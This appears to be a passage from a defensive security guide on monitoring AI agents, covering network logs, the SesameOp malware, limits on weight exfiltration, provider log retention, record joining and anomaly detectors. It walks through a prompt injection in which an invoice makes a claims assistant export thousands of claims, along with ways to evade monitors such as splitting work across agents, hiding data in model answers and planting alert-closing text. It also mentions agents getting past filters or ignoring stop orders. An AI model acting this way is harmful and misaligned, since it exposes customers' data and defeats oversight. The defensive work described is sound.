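An attacker who controls a server can turn off its logging, but the attacker's traffic still has to cross network equipment that they may not control. Records from that equipment are most useful for finding out where data went and how much left, and they show less about what the data contained.

### Four places to watch

Before a program contacts a service such as `api.openai.com`, its computer normally looks up the service's numeric address on a name server. The name server's log shows the time, the computer and the name, which is often enough to discover that someone has started using a new AI service. The log doesn't show whether the program then connected or how much data it sent. Computers store recent results, so a hundred connections may produce only one lookup, and a program that already has the numeric address doesn't need one. Name servers can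 also block lookups of unapproved names, though an agent in an OpenAI training run got past such a filter in September 2026.

Routers and firewalls can produce flow records, which list the two addresses in each connection, its start and end times, and the bytes sent each way. For the ordinary car claim, a flow record might show 20 kilobytes going to the model provider and two coming back. If the hijacked assistant sent the model forty more files of that size, about 820 kilobytes would go out, but a long medical report could produce the same amount of traffic. Many applications also keep one connection open for a series of requests, and the flow record combines their byte counts.

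An outbound proxy is a server that forwards web requests from other machines. If the firewall blocks every other way out, all outbound web traffic has to go through the proxy. The proxy can require a login, so its log can include the account that made each request, while a flow record has only an address. It can also block requests to sites that aren't on an approved list.

A model gateway does the same job for model calls. The claims assistant sends its request to the gateway, which checks the assistant's identity, records the request, adds the insurer's provider key and sends it on. The gateway can read the prompt because the assistant addressed the request to it. Laptops and application servers no longer need a copy of the provider key, so an attacker who breaks into one won't find the key. But the gateway can record only the calls that programs send through it, and Datadog's team found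 applications that bypassed its gateway. Attackers can also target the gateway software, as they did with the malicious versions of LiteLLM.

| Vantage point | What it shows about the car claim | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Name server | The assistant's server looked up the model provider | Whether it connected, and any repeat calls |
| Flow records | 20 kilobytes went out and two came back | The content, and sometimes which of several services at that address received it |
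| Proxy without inspection | `claims-assistant` connected to the provider's site | The prompt and the answer |
| Model gateway | The prompt, answer, model and token counts | File reads, emails and everything else that isn't a model call |

### What encryption hides

Calls to hosted models normally use TLS, the standard encryption for web traffic. TLS hides the prompt, the answer, the API key and the exact page or function requested. Network equipment can still record the IP addresses, timing and volume of the traffic. It can often read the server's name too, because many programs send it unencrypted when they open a connection, though a newer extension to TLS hides it.

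A proxy can recover the content by decrypting outbound traffic. The insurer first installs its own signing certificate on every computer. When a program connects to the mail provider's site, the proxy presents a substitute certificate signed by the insurer, and the program accepts it. The proxy reads the request, then opens a second encrypted connection to the real site. Its log could show that the assistant sent the mail system a request to forward all mail to a stranger instead of a request to save a draft.

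Inspection intrudes considerably on privacy. The same proxy could read a handler's bank password and her messages to her doctor, and its log would collect secrets from the whole company in one place. Employers can exempt health and banking sites, but then they can't inspect anything an attacker sends through those sites. Inspection also makes services less reliable, because some programs accept only a service's own certificate and stop working behind such a proxy, and a proxy failure cuts off every service that depends on it. For model calls, a gateway provides much the same information with fewer of these problems. The insurer could therefore limit inspection to servers, where nobody does personal browsing.

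### Separating an agent's traffic from a person's

Megas and colleagues call it "easy" to tell human activity from AI activity once an organisation logs AI traffic separately, but their entry on network monitoring doesn't explain how to separate that traffic. How easy the traffic is to separate depends on where the agent runs.

The insurer can easily distinguish the claims assistant's traffic from its employees' by putting the assistant's server on a separate part of the network and giving it a public address that no employee's computer uses. Outside services will record that address, so the hosted mail system's log will also show which activity came from the assistant and which from the handlers. Otherwise, equipment at the edge of the network usually replaces all internal addresses with one shared public address, and the mail provider can't tell the assistant and the handlers apart by address.

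A coding agent on a developer's laptop uses the same IP address as the developer, so flow records can't show which of them made a connection. EDR can show which program opened it. To separate their traffic, the insurer could run the agent in a container or virtual machine with its own address, or give it a separate login for the proxy. The firewall also has to block direct connections, because a program that the agent starts may ignore the proxy settings. If the agent controls the developer's own browser, neither method will work, because both sets of requests come from the same program.

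Separate addresses also make agents easier to restrict. Megas and colleagues recommend giving agents access only to the networks they need. The claims assistant probably needs to reach only the login system, the document store, the model gateway and the mail system.

### Signals worth checking

The assistant has only four approved destinations, so its first connection to a fifth should trigger an alert. The same rule would be useless on developers' laptops, which contact new sites all day. The rule should compare domain names where possible, because cloud services often change their IP addresses.

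The insurer can find traffic out of proportion to a task by comparing flow records with the application's token counts. A request of 5,000 tokens contains about 20 kilobytes of text. If 20 megabytes went out during that request, nearly all of it was something other than the text. It might be photographs of the damaged car or stolen files.

Once the insurer has a gateway, only the gateway should contact model providers. A lookup or flow record from any other machine means something has bypassed the gateway, most often a developer trying a new tool or an employee using a chatbot in a browser. A payroll server that contacts a model provider is more worrying, because nobody uses it to write code or letters. Even then, the analyst should first check whether a software update has added an AI feature.

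Microsoft sells alerts for incoming traffic to a customer's AI service. It rates requests from the Tor network, and from addresses it has linked to other attacks, as high severity. Two medium-severity alerts are meant to catch attempts to run up the customer's bill. The first is triggered by a volume of requests that is unusual for that service, and the second by large numbers of identical requests. A faulty program that keeps retrying the same request could also trigger the second alert.

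### SesameOp

Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) describes malware that relayed commands and stolen results through OpenAI's service, which many companies use every day. Microsoft's incident response team found the malware in July 2025 while investigating intruders who had been in an organisation's systems for several months.

The attackers hid the malware in a library that a legitimate program loaded when it started. The malware carried an OpenAI API key and used it to list the "assistants" in the attackers' account. OpenAI's customers normally create assistants to do particular jobs with a model, but the attackers used the description field of each one as a signal:

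- `SLEEP` told the malware to wait for a period given in a stored message.
- `Payload` told it to fetch a message, delete the message and its assistant from the account, decrypt the command and run it on the infected computer.
- `Result` told the attackers that output was ready. The malware encrypted the output, posted it as a message and created a new assistant named after the infected computer.

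None of this required a model to generate anything. OpenAI disabled the key and the account, and found that the account had made only a limited number of calls. Microsoft says the attackers misused a normal feature rather than exploiting a flaw. OpenAI had scheduled that interface for retirement in August 2026, but another service that stores messages could serve the same purpose.

DNS logs would have shown lookups of `api.openai.com`, and flow records would have shown connections to OpenAI. The malware used the computer's default web proxy unless the attackers specified another, so an alert for traffic that bypassed the proxy would probably not have fired. An inspecting proxy could have decrypted the TLS traffic, but the commands and results inside it were encrypted separately. The proxy might still have revealed an unfamiliar API key and an account with many assistants that never ran a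 model.

Security teams also look for beaconing, in which malware contacts its controller at regular intervals. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) reprints NIST's catalogue of security controls, which includes looking for beaconing among its techniques against data theft. SesameOp's `SLEEP` messages let the attackers change the interval, which would make a fixed pattern harder to find.

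Microsoft published a search for programs that contacted `api.openai.com`. For each program, it counts the connections, the days on which they occurred and the computers involved. The search relies on EDR data to identify the program. A browser might appear on 800 of the insurer's computers, while a little-known programming utility appears on two and connects every day. The utility deserves a closer look, although some programming tools now have legitimate AI features.

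A gateway would have given the insurer a stronger defence. If the firewall had let only the gateway reach OpenAI, the malware's direct calls would have failed and left a record. The attackers would have needed one of the insurer's own accounts to use the gateway, and the gateway would have logged their messages.

### How long a terabyte takes to leave

A stolen file of model weights is much harder to hide in ordinary traffic than a short command. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 500 billion parameters takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing the number of bits by the permitted outbound rate gives the shortest possible transfer time. The last column shows the same calculation for 4 kilobytes of text, enough for the names and bank details of the forty claimants.

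| Permitted rate | One terabyte of weights | Forty claimants' details |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.03 seconds |
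| 100 kilobits per second | 2.5 years | 0.3 seconds |

With outbound traffic limited to 1 megabit per second, the security team would have three months to notice the theft of the model's weights, whereas at 10 gigabits per second the theft could be over before an analyst opened the alert. These figures assume that the thief can use all the permitted bandwidth. If ordinary traffic uses nine-tenths of it, the transfer takes ten times as long. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) examines how a thief can shorten the transfer by compressing the weights. Reducing them to a quarter of their size cuts the transfer time to a quarter. The limit also has to cover all network exits together, because otherwise the thief could send part of the file through each.

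Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes limits on how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its model weights. The company hopes eventually to set these limits so low that a thief would struggle to finish stealing the weights before being detected, even after taking over much of its systems. Unusual use of bandwidth can also trigger a block. In May 2025 Anthropic called these controls preliminary and experimental, and it published neither the rate limits nor a measured detection rate. To set the limits, staff had to find out how data was leaving the company's systems, which Anthropic said improved detection and response. It also described the limits as a step towards keeping weights on networks with no outside connection, if that becomes necessary.

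*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) goes further than Anthropic's limits, which it cites as an example. It recommends that every message leaving a model server match an incoming request. A hijacked server could then send data only in response to a request. An outside accomplice could still send those requests, so the provider would also have to check who its users are.

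Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft for developers that need protection against the most capable governments. Anthropic's 2025 measures did not attempt to provide that protection. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it still holds if attackers take over the software or nobody notices the theft. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted physical media, which could make it impractical to train one model across several sites. The draft does not resolve this problem.

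A strict limit can also get in the way of legitimate users. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. But answers sent to customers count towards the same total. Text generally compresses much better than weights do, so a developer can compress the answers and set a lower limit. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves. They warn that the approach works only if the model is much larger than the output it has to send.

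The insurer's letter-sorting model meets this condition, even if it takes up only 26 gigabytes. If it sorts 2,000 letters a week and sends 500 bytes about each, it sends one megabyte of results a week. Under a limit of 10 kilobits per second, sending them would take about 13 minutes a week, while a thief would need eight months to copy the weights. The server's logs would also have to fit within the limit. But if the insurer's fine-tuning is in a separate file a hundredth of the size, a thief could copy that file in two and a half days.

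### Why small secrets get through

No workable limit on connection speed would prevent the theft of the forty claimants' details, because they could be sent in a third of a second even at the slowest rate in the table. An API key or password is smaller and would take even less time. Slowing the connection further would block the assistant's legitimate emails long before it made these thefts difficult.

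A hijacked model server can hide data in its answers by choosing between words that are almost equally likely, so an attacker may not need to send a separate message. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a way to detect this on four models by rerunning the same prompts on trusted servers. Some attacks that leaked only a few hundredths of a bit per token went undetected for 250 answers. They conclude that limiting leaks to such rates could slow the theft of weights enough but would not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a terabyte would take about 270 trillion tokens, but leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,500, which a busy service could produce in minutes.

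For small secrets, a list of approved destinations is more useful than a limit on transfer speed, because it restricts where even one short message can go. The list would not have stopped SesameOp at a company that allowed every computer to contact OpenAI. Such a company has a better chance of detecting the theft earlier, when a program reads the secret from a file or database, before encrypting it.

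## Who holds the records, and how are they joined and protected?

When the claims assistant calls a hosted model, up to three organisations record parts of the request: the model provider, the cloud company that hosts the insurer's servers and storage, and the insurer. None of them can follow the request from start to finish.

| Organisation | What it can see | Its blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Prompts, answers, requested tool calls and the key used, for all its customers | Whether the application ran a tool call, where the result went, and which handler asked, unless the application passes on her identity |
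| Cloud host | Use of the insurer's cloud account, new servers, traffic volumes and, if the insurer turns on logging, reads from storage | Whether a file read has anything to do with the claim in hand |
| Insurer | Its own application, documents, laptops, network and sign-ins | The provider's internal systems, and the same attacker's requests to other customers |

The cloud host sees more when it also runs the model. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, any prompts and answers retained for safety checks stay with the cloud company, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The insurer should therefore find out in advance which company would warn it of misuse.

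### Zero data retention

Many companies with confidential data ask for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't keep prompts or answers after processing a request. Without this arrangement, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days. Customers need OpenAI's approval for zero retention, and even then some features store data, such as uploaded files and saved conversations, until the customer deletes it. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse material. If the model uses an outside company's tool server, that company's retention rules apply to the data the server receives.

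A provider that keeps no records can still check each request as it arrives, but it can't compare it with earlier ones. Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one gets past the model's safeguards. A single variation may look like an oddly worded question. Requests made with a stolen key can also look ordinary one at a time. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an agent that continues after being told to stop. A check on one request would miss this if the order to stop came in an earlier one.

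On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began to require that conversations with its most capable models be retained for 30 days, even for business customers who had zero retention for other models. By default its staff can't read these conversations, but a small group of approved reviewers can in limited cases, such as when automated systems flag possible harm. Each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change.

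Some customers could not accept these terms. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a company adding another trusted data vendor must notify its own customers and update contracts. Rules on legal or drug-safety documents may also restrict who can read them. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic argued for keeping data for "a meaningful period of time" without showing that the period had to be 30 days.

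### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September 2026 as a way to monitor across requests without Anthropic holding the data. It opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November. In the meantime, it offered eligible customers zero retention on two of the affected models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so it presumably could not search those customers' traffic for patterns spanning several requests.

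With EFS, prompts and answers go to storage in the customer's own cloud account, and Anthropic and its cloud partners delete their temporary copies. The customer controls the encryption keys, access rules and audit log. Automated software searches the stored records for signs of stolen credentials, attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and agents that exceed their users' intentions. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that the customer must keep the records for 30 days and that the software makes "occasional 15-minute scans".

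If the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a Safety Case. According to Abdullahi's *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*, the case includes its status, the category of harm and the identifiers of the flagged transcripts. It contains no prompts or answers. The customer can send it to a SIEM, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). On Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company operates the whole process. Anthropic also receives an alert but can't open the related data.

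Accounts differ on what the customer can read. Abdullahi writes that the customer's security team reviews the flagged transcripts. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026), which draws on Anthropic's documentation, reports that the customer's staff can't directly read the stored safety records. Both could be right if the team reads its own copies of the conversations. The insurer should therefore record the provider's identifier for each request in its own text store, because otherwise a Safety Case might refer to conversations that nobody at the insurer can find.

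EFS has other gaps. On Anthropic's own platform, it covers requests through the main Messages interface, but not uploaded files, batch results or sessions of agents that Anthropic hosts. In September, Help Net Security noted that Anthropic had not disclosed how much past traffic the software considers at once, so customers can't tell how far apart an attacker would have to space requests to avoid detection. An attacker with keys from several companies would leave part of the evidence in each company's storage. Anthropic could compare the resulting alerts, but a company whose share of the activity was too small to trigger one might never learn of the attack.

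Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, though customers pay for the storage and need staff to review the alerts. The announcement gives no detection or false-positive rate. The customers it quotes mostly praise control over their data, and none reports how many attacks the system caught.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. The customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only the alert's category and severity, which it can use to decide whether to act against the account. A customer who thinks the alert is wrong can share the conversation. OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. In cases of severe risk, its staff may then read flagged content.

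Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, argues in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that zero retention moves the work of investigation to the customer. He adds that Private Safety Processing is no substitute for a company's own forensic record. An insurer that chooses zero retention therefore depends more on its own records.

### Joining the records

The most reliable way to join records is to put the same identifiers in all of them. The application creates a session identifier when the handler opens a conversation and a trace identifier for each request, then passes both to every system it calls. The application's code should set these identifiers, because a hijacked model could otherwise label its actions with someone else's session. Login systems and network equipment usually have no field for them, so analysts can match their records only by account, address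 and time.

The application can also pass details of the user with each model call. *Unified Security Intelligence*, a Microsoft blog post by singhabhi (2025), describes how this works on Microsoft's cloud. The application attaches its own name and the user's identifier and network address to the call, and these appear in the model service's audit log and in security alerts. An alert about a suspicious prompt can then identify the user as well as the application.

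These joins can fail without an error message. One sample query in the post looks for people with both failed sign-ins and failed prompt checks by matching the application's `end_user_id` to the login system's `UserPrincipalName`. But the sample application log contains the identifier `user_550e8400`, while a `UserPrincipalName` normally looks like an email address. The query would find no matches, and an analyst could conclude that nobody was under attack. Another query is meant to find users flagged by both the application and Microsoft's alerts, but it matches only the application's name, so it could pair one handler's failed check with an alert about another. Running a harmless test event through each query would expose both faults.

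A common event format reduces such mistakes by giving each kind of information one name and one form. The queries in the Microsoft post use three field names for a person: `end_user_id`, `UserPrincipalName` and `AccountUpn`. One widely used format is the Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework, which AWS, Splunk and other companies launched in 2022. Someone still has to decide which fields mean the same thing when converting records to it, and the insurer should keep the original records in case that decision was wrong.

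The systems' clocks also have to agree. If the document store's clock runs 90 seconds fast, a file read may seem to happen after the upload it made possible. Computers can correct their clocks over the network, and logs should use a single time zone. It also helps to record both when an event happened and when the SIEM received it. Within a trace, parent identifiers show which step started which, even if the clocks are wrong.

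### A theft in eight records

Suppose the insurer now lets the claims assistant export large groups of claims, for example after a hailstorm, and send files to outside loss adjusters through an approved file-transfer service. The insurer has dropped its old limit of thirty files in ten minutes because bulk exports kept exceeding it.

A fraudster then emails an invoice with hidden instructions for the assistant to export thousands of motor claims and upload them to his own account at the same file-transfer service. The model has to request the export only once, and the application's code then exports and uploads the claims. The model provider sees the request but never receives the files.

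| Time | Layer | What the record shows | Ordinary explanation | How it joins the session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:10 | Identity | The handler signs in from her usual laptop | Her shift is starting | Account |
| 14:05:20 | Devices | Her browser uploads an invoice from an outside email | Handlers do this all day | Account and file hash |
| 14:06:02 | Data | `claims-assistant` reads the invoice | She asked about it | Session identifier |
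| 14:06:09 | Identity | The assistant obtains a one-hour token for bulk exports | Every bulk export begins this way | Session identifier |
| 14:06:15–14:31:15 | Data | The assistant's account reads 3,000 claim files | Last week's hailstorm review read 5,000 | Session identifier |
| 14:31:20 | Compute | The assistant's server starts a compression program | The application compresses every export | Process and container |
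| 14:32:05 | Network | The server sends 15 megabytes to the file-transfer service | Adjusters often receive files of this size | Server address and time |
| 14:33:00 | Data | The assistant deletes its temporary archive | It cleans up after every export | Session identifier |

An alarm on any one of these rows would fire repeatedly on an ordinary day. The application's trace adds that at 14:05:50 the handler asked whether the invoice for one car was complete. Once the records are joined, it is hard to find an innocent explanation for the sequence. Seven seconds after opening an outsider's document to answer that question, the assistant obtained permission for a bulk export. It then read 3,000 other claims and sent them out of the company. A hailstorm no longer explains this activity, because nobody had asked for a review of hail damage.

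An alarm with a limit of twenty unrelated claimants per session would fire at about 14:06:25, almost 26 minutes before the upload. The application should take the claim number from the screen the handler is working on, because a hijacked model might misreport its task. The records also have to arrive quickly. If the document store delivered its log hourly, with the next delivery at 15:00, the alarm would come after the theft.

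### Without the session identifier

Suppose the document store records only the account `claims-assistant` and the time of each read. With 500 handlers each making 20 requests in an eight-hour day, the assistant handles about 21 requests a minute. More than 500 would arrive during the 25-minute export, all under the same account. If each takes 5.3 seconds, as the ordinary car claim did, about two are in progress at any moment, so an investigator can't tell from the time alone which request caused a particular read.

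The alarm on unrelated claimants would not work, because the log no longer shows which session made the reads. A rule that counted the account's total reads would still detect the increase. But if a colleague were running a real hailstorm review of 5,000 claims that afternoon, an analyst would probably attribute all 8,000 reads to that review.

The missing identifier would also make it harder to measure the damage from the theft. The insurer might have to treat all 8,000 claimants as possible victims, although the fraudster took the files of only 3,000. An investigator who guessed from the timing could blame an innocent handler who opened a claim in the same second.

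### Many agents that each look normal

The fraudster could also split the work among 100 agents that each read 30 files. Together they would collect the same 3,000, but no single session would look large.

Adding up the agents' activity can reveal the theft. Suppose each of the 100 agents normally reads 20 files an hour, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number usually varies) of 10. An agent that reads 30 is only one standard deviation above normal. If the agents' workloads vary independently, the standard deviation of their total is 10 × √100 = 100. If every agent reads 30 files, the total is 3,000 instead of 2,000, which is ten standard deviations above normal.

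Real workloads are correlated, because a storm or a Monday morning makes every agent busier. If the correlation between each pair of agents is 0.2, the standard deviation of the total becomes √(100 × 10² × (1 + 99 × 0.2)), or about 456. The same 1,000 extra files are then only 2.2 standard deviations above normal, an increase that a busy morning could also produce.

Searching for something the sessions share is often more informative. All 100 agents might have opened the same invoice, used the same key, taken orders from the same parent agent or sent files to the same place. The Microsoft post by singhabhi includes such a rule, which fires when at least five users send an identical prompt within an hour. The post describes this as a sign of an organised attack, but if the claims assistant had a "Summarise this claim" button, all handlers who clicked it would send the same prompt. An attacker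 could also avoid the rule by changing one character each time, which gives each prompt a different hash. Changing the destination takes more effort, so grouping sessions by where they send data may work better.

Grouping records by session alone would also have split up an operation described in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report. The operation targeted about 50 organisations, according to Help Net Security. An agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next, so grouping by those credentials would have linked the activity better than grouping by session.

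### Protecting the records

An intruder who can edit the log can remove the row that makes the sequence suspicious. The insurer should send records immediately to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but prevents anyone from changing or deleting old ones for a set period. This storage should belong to a separate cloud account with different administrators. Otherwise an attacker who takes over the main account could delete both the assistant's logs and the EFS records.

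The code around the model should send the entries, rather than the model or its tools. It should use an account that can add entries but can't read, change or delete them. A hijacked server could still send false entries or none at all, so the insurer also needs the records kept by the document store and the network. If each entry has a sequence number, a gap in the numbers will show that some are missing.

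A hash chain can reveal changes to existing log entries. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry breaks its link to the next. An attacker who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, but the insurer can detect this by copying the latest hash to another system every few minutes. If the hashes still match, the entries haven't changed since the copy was made, though they may have been false when the application wrote them.

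#### Secrets in logs

Logs often collect passwords and keys by accident. A developer may paste a password into a prompt, or a failed tool call may return an error message that contains an API key. The alerts in the Microsoft post show analysts only the first 80 characters of a prompt, but even that much can include a bank account number or a password.

Software should mask keys and other secrets before the records reach the SIEM, where many more people can read them. If a key gets through, the security team should replace it rather than just hide the entry, because someone may already have copied it. Append-only storage makes such a leak worse, because nobody can delete the key until the retention period ends.

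The insurer can reduce this difficulty by encrypting the text for each claim with a separate key and storing the keys elsewhere. Destroying one key makes that claim's text unreadable while leaving the log entries and their hashes intact. This may also help when a claimant has a legal right to have her data deleted, though the insurer should check whether its regulator accepts the method as deletion.

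#### Untrusted text in logs

Attackers can write some of the text that ends up in a log, including prompts, file names and the labels that programs use to identify themselves. If the logging software writes plain lines of text, a file name containing a line break can create a fake entry, such as "bulk export approved by supervisor". A structured format prevents this by keeping the whole name inside its own field.

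The danger is greater when the security team uses a language model to summarise alerts. The fraudster's invoice could include a sentence saying that the export is an authorised test and that the alert should be closed. The model might follow it, just as the claims assistant followed the first instruction. Telling the model that logged text is untrusted may help, but it isn't a reliable defence. A safer design lets the model suggest a priority but not close alerts or delete records, and shows the analyst the original entries beside the summary.

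### How long to keep records

A customer investigating EchoLeak would have needed more than 30 days of records. The insurer could keep prompts and answers for 90 days, and keep the much smaller records of accounts, times, identifiers and hashes for a year or more. The insurer should suspend deletion for the affected sessions when an incident begins.

Privacy law favours shorter retention periods. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but it doesn't set a general retention period. The insurer therefore has to justify the periods it chooses, and possible future usefulness is a weak reason to keep injury reports in a security log.

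The EU AI Act requires systems that it classes as high-risk to be able to record events automatically. The companies that supply these systems and the organisations that use them must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. This duty applies even if the model provider retains nothing, and a customer who relied on the provider's 30-day logs would not meet it.

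These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in listed sensitive areas, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law, in force since 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for those systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and medical devices.

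An assistant that drafts emails about car repairs probably isn't high-risk. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health insurance, so an insurer could easily own one system with the six-month duty and another without it. Keeping the basic records for a year would meet the minimum for both.

### Limits on monitoring employees

The records that expose a hijacked assistant also show how quickly a handler works, when she takes breaks and what she asks for help with. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an employee whose company had read his private messages on a work account. The Romanian courts had not properly checked whether the company had told him in advance about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, an employer with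 a works council, which represents the staff, generally needs the council's agreement before introducing software that can monitor their behaviour or performance.

The AI Act also lists systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. A detector that looks for stolen accounts may fall outside this category, but the insurer would find that much harder to argue if managers began using the detector's scores in appraisals. The insurer's written rules should restrict the records to security work.

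The SIEM can also replace each handler's name with a consistent code, so that analysts look up the name only when an investigation requires it. A separate log should record each lookup. Anthropic similarly logs when its reviewers open a customer's conversation.

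## How does a detector decide that behaviour is unusual?

Even after joining its records, the insurer has far more sessions than analysts can read, so a program has to choose which ones they see. Suppose an agent that checks claims for missing documents normally reads 20 files an hour, but one afternoon it reads 400 in an hour. A manager may have asked it to review every hail claim, or an invoice may have contained a hidden instruction to collect other claimants' files. A detector could assess this event using a fixed rule, a statistical baseline, a sequence model or a language model.

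### A fixed rule

A fixed rule compares activity with a limit someone has set, such as 100 files an hour. It needs no record of past activity and almost no computing power, and an analyst can see at once why it fired. It would catch the 400 reads, but it would also fire for a hail review. An attacker who kept the agent to 99 files an hour could take about 1,900 extra files a day without triggering it.

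Rules work better for actions that no legitimate task involves, such as opening a decoy file. Several of Microsoft's published alerts cover this kind of behaviour. One fires when an AI application shares a web address that Microsoft knows is used for phishing. Another detects "ASCII smuggling", in which an attacker hides instructions in invisible characters. Microsoft rates both alerts as high severity.

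Other alerts on the list depend on an application's past behaviour, and Microsoft rates none of them as high. The closest match for the 400 reads is "Anomalous tool invocation", which fires when an application tries to use a tool in a way that differs from expected behaviour. Microsoft rates this alert low and doesn't explain how the expected behaviour is determined.

### A statistical baseline

A statistical baseline sets the limit from the agent's own history. The usual measure is the standardised score, or z-score:

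*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the new count, *μ* is the average of past counts and *σ* is their standard deviation. If the agent's average is 20 and its standard deviation is 10, 400 reads give a score of (400 − 20) / 10 = 38. A common rule is to alert above 3, which for this agent means more than 50 reads. If the counts followed a normal distribution (the bell curve), harmless activity would exceed that limit about once in 740 hours, or once a month for an agent that works around the clock.

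Counts of computer activity are often heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values occur much more often than a bell curve predicts. Suppose the agent reads 12 files in 98 of every 100 hours, and 412 in the other two, when it does a bulk review. The average is still 20, but the standard deviation is now 56. The limit rises to 188 files, so a thief could make the agent read 150 files in an hour, more than twelve times the usual number, without triggering an alert. The bulk reviews also cause about 14 false alarms a month. The 400 reads score 6.8, slightly less than the 7.0 of a routine bulk review.

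The 150 reads would stand out if the detector used the median (the middle value, here 12) instead of the average, and replaced the standard deviation with a measure that a few extreme hours barely affect. Every bulk review would still set off the alert. The method also doesn't account for which files the agent reads, so reading 20 strangers' injury reports in an hour would score zero.

### A sequence model

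A sequence model learns which action usually follows which. The simplest version counts every pair of consecutive actions in past records. Suppose that after reading a file, the agent reads another 30% of the time and otherwise writes a note or finishes the task. The probability that nine more reads directly follow the first is then 0.3⁹, or about one in 50,000, so the model can raise an alert long before the agent reaches 100 files.

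That calculation assumes that each action depends only on the one before it. In a hail review, though, an eleventh read is almost certain after the first ten. More complex models use the whole sequence and can learn this if past records contain enough reviews. But a sequence model may miss 400 reads if the agent makes them in 200 short tasks, each with two reads and a note in the usual order.

An agent can also do the same job in several valid orders. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes a detector that learns the normal order from past runs and allows for this variation. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (2026) simplifies the sequence by sorting actions into four types: looking something up, checking earlier work, planning, and everything else, such as writing a file. Four hundred reads of new files would become one long run of lookups, even if the tools had different names. The software can't recognise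 planning from tool calls and relies on the model to label it, so a hijacked model could give a false label.

### A language model that reads the trace

A second language model can check the agent's trace against its task to assess whether the actions serve that task. It should flag the agent for opening an unrelated claim when a handler asked whether one invoice was complete, but accept all 400 reads when a manager asked for a hail review. The other three methods can't make this distinction unless someone also gives them the task.

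AlignmentCheck, part of Meta's LlamaFirewall security software, works this way. It gives a model the original request along with a list of the steps the agent has taken, and the model judges whether the newest step serves some purpose other than the user's, according to *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026). The model sees the name and arguments of each tool call but not the result. It therefore never reads the tampered invoice, but it also can't see why the agent changed course.

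This method needs much more computing power. If each action takes 50 tokens to describe, reviewing all 400 once takes 20,000 tokens. AlignmentCheck reviews every action together with the earlier ones, which adds up to about 4 million tokens. Adding the text of the files, at 5,000 tokens each, would bring a single review to about 2 million.

The reviewing model can also be wrong, for example when a request is as vague as "sort out this claim", which could justify almost any action. The model's verdicts vary slightly when a check is repeated. When Abbasi and colleagues repeated about 500 checks with each of two models, 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

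The table assumes the limits above, evenly spaced reads and a language model that judges correctly.

| Method | Alert on the 400 reads | Alert on a hail review? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | After 15 minutes | Yes | Someone has to keep the limit up to date |
| Statistical baseline (standard deviation of 10) | After 8 minutes | Yes | Weeks of history |
| Sequence model | After 90 seconds | Yes, unless it has learned such reviews | Past traces, and retraining when tools change |
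| Language model | At the first unrelated file | No, if the trace includes the manager's request | Up to 4 million tokens for this hour |

An alert reduces the damage only if something stops the agent. *TrajAD* (2026) describes a trained model that checks an agent's steps as the agent works and, when it finds an anomaly, halts the agent before the next step. Abbasi and colleagues note that TrajAD's tests on unfamiliar kinds of work used procedural mistakes rather than attacks.

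### Why baselines built for people fail on agents

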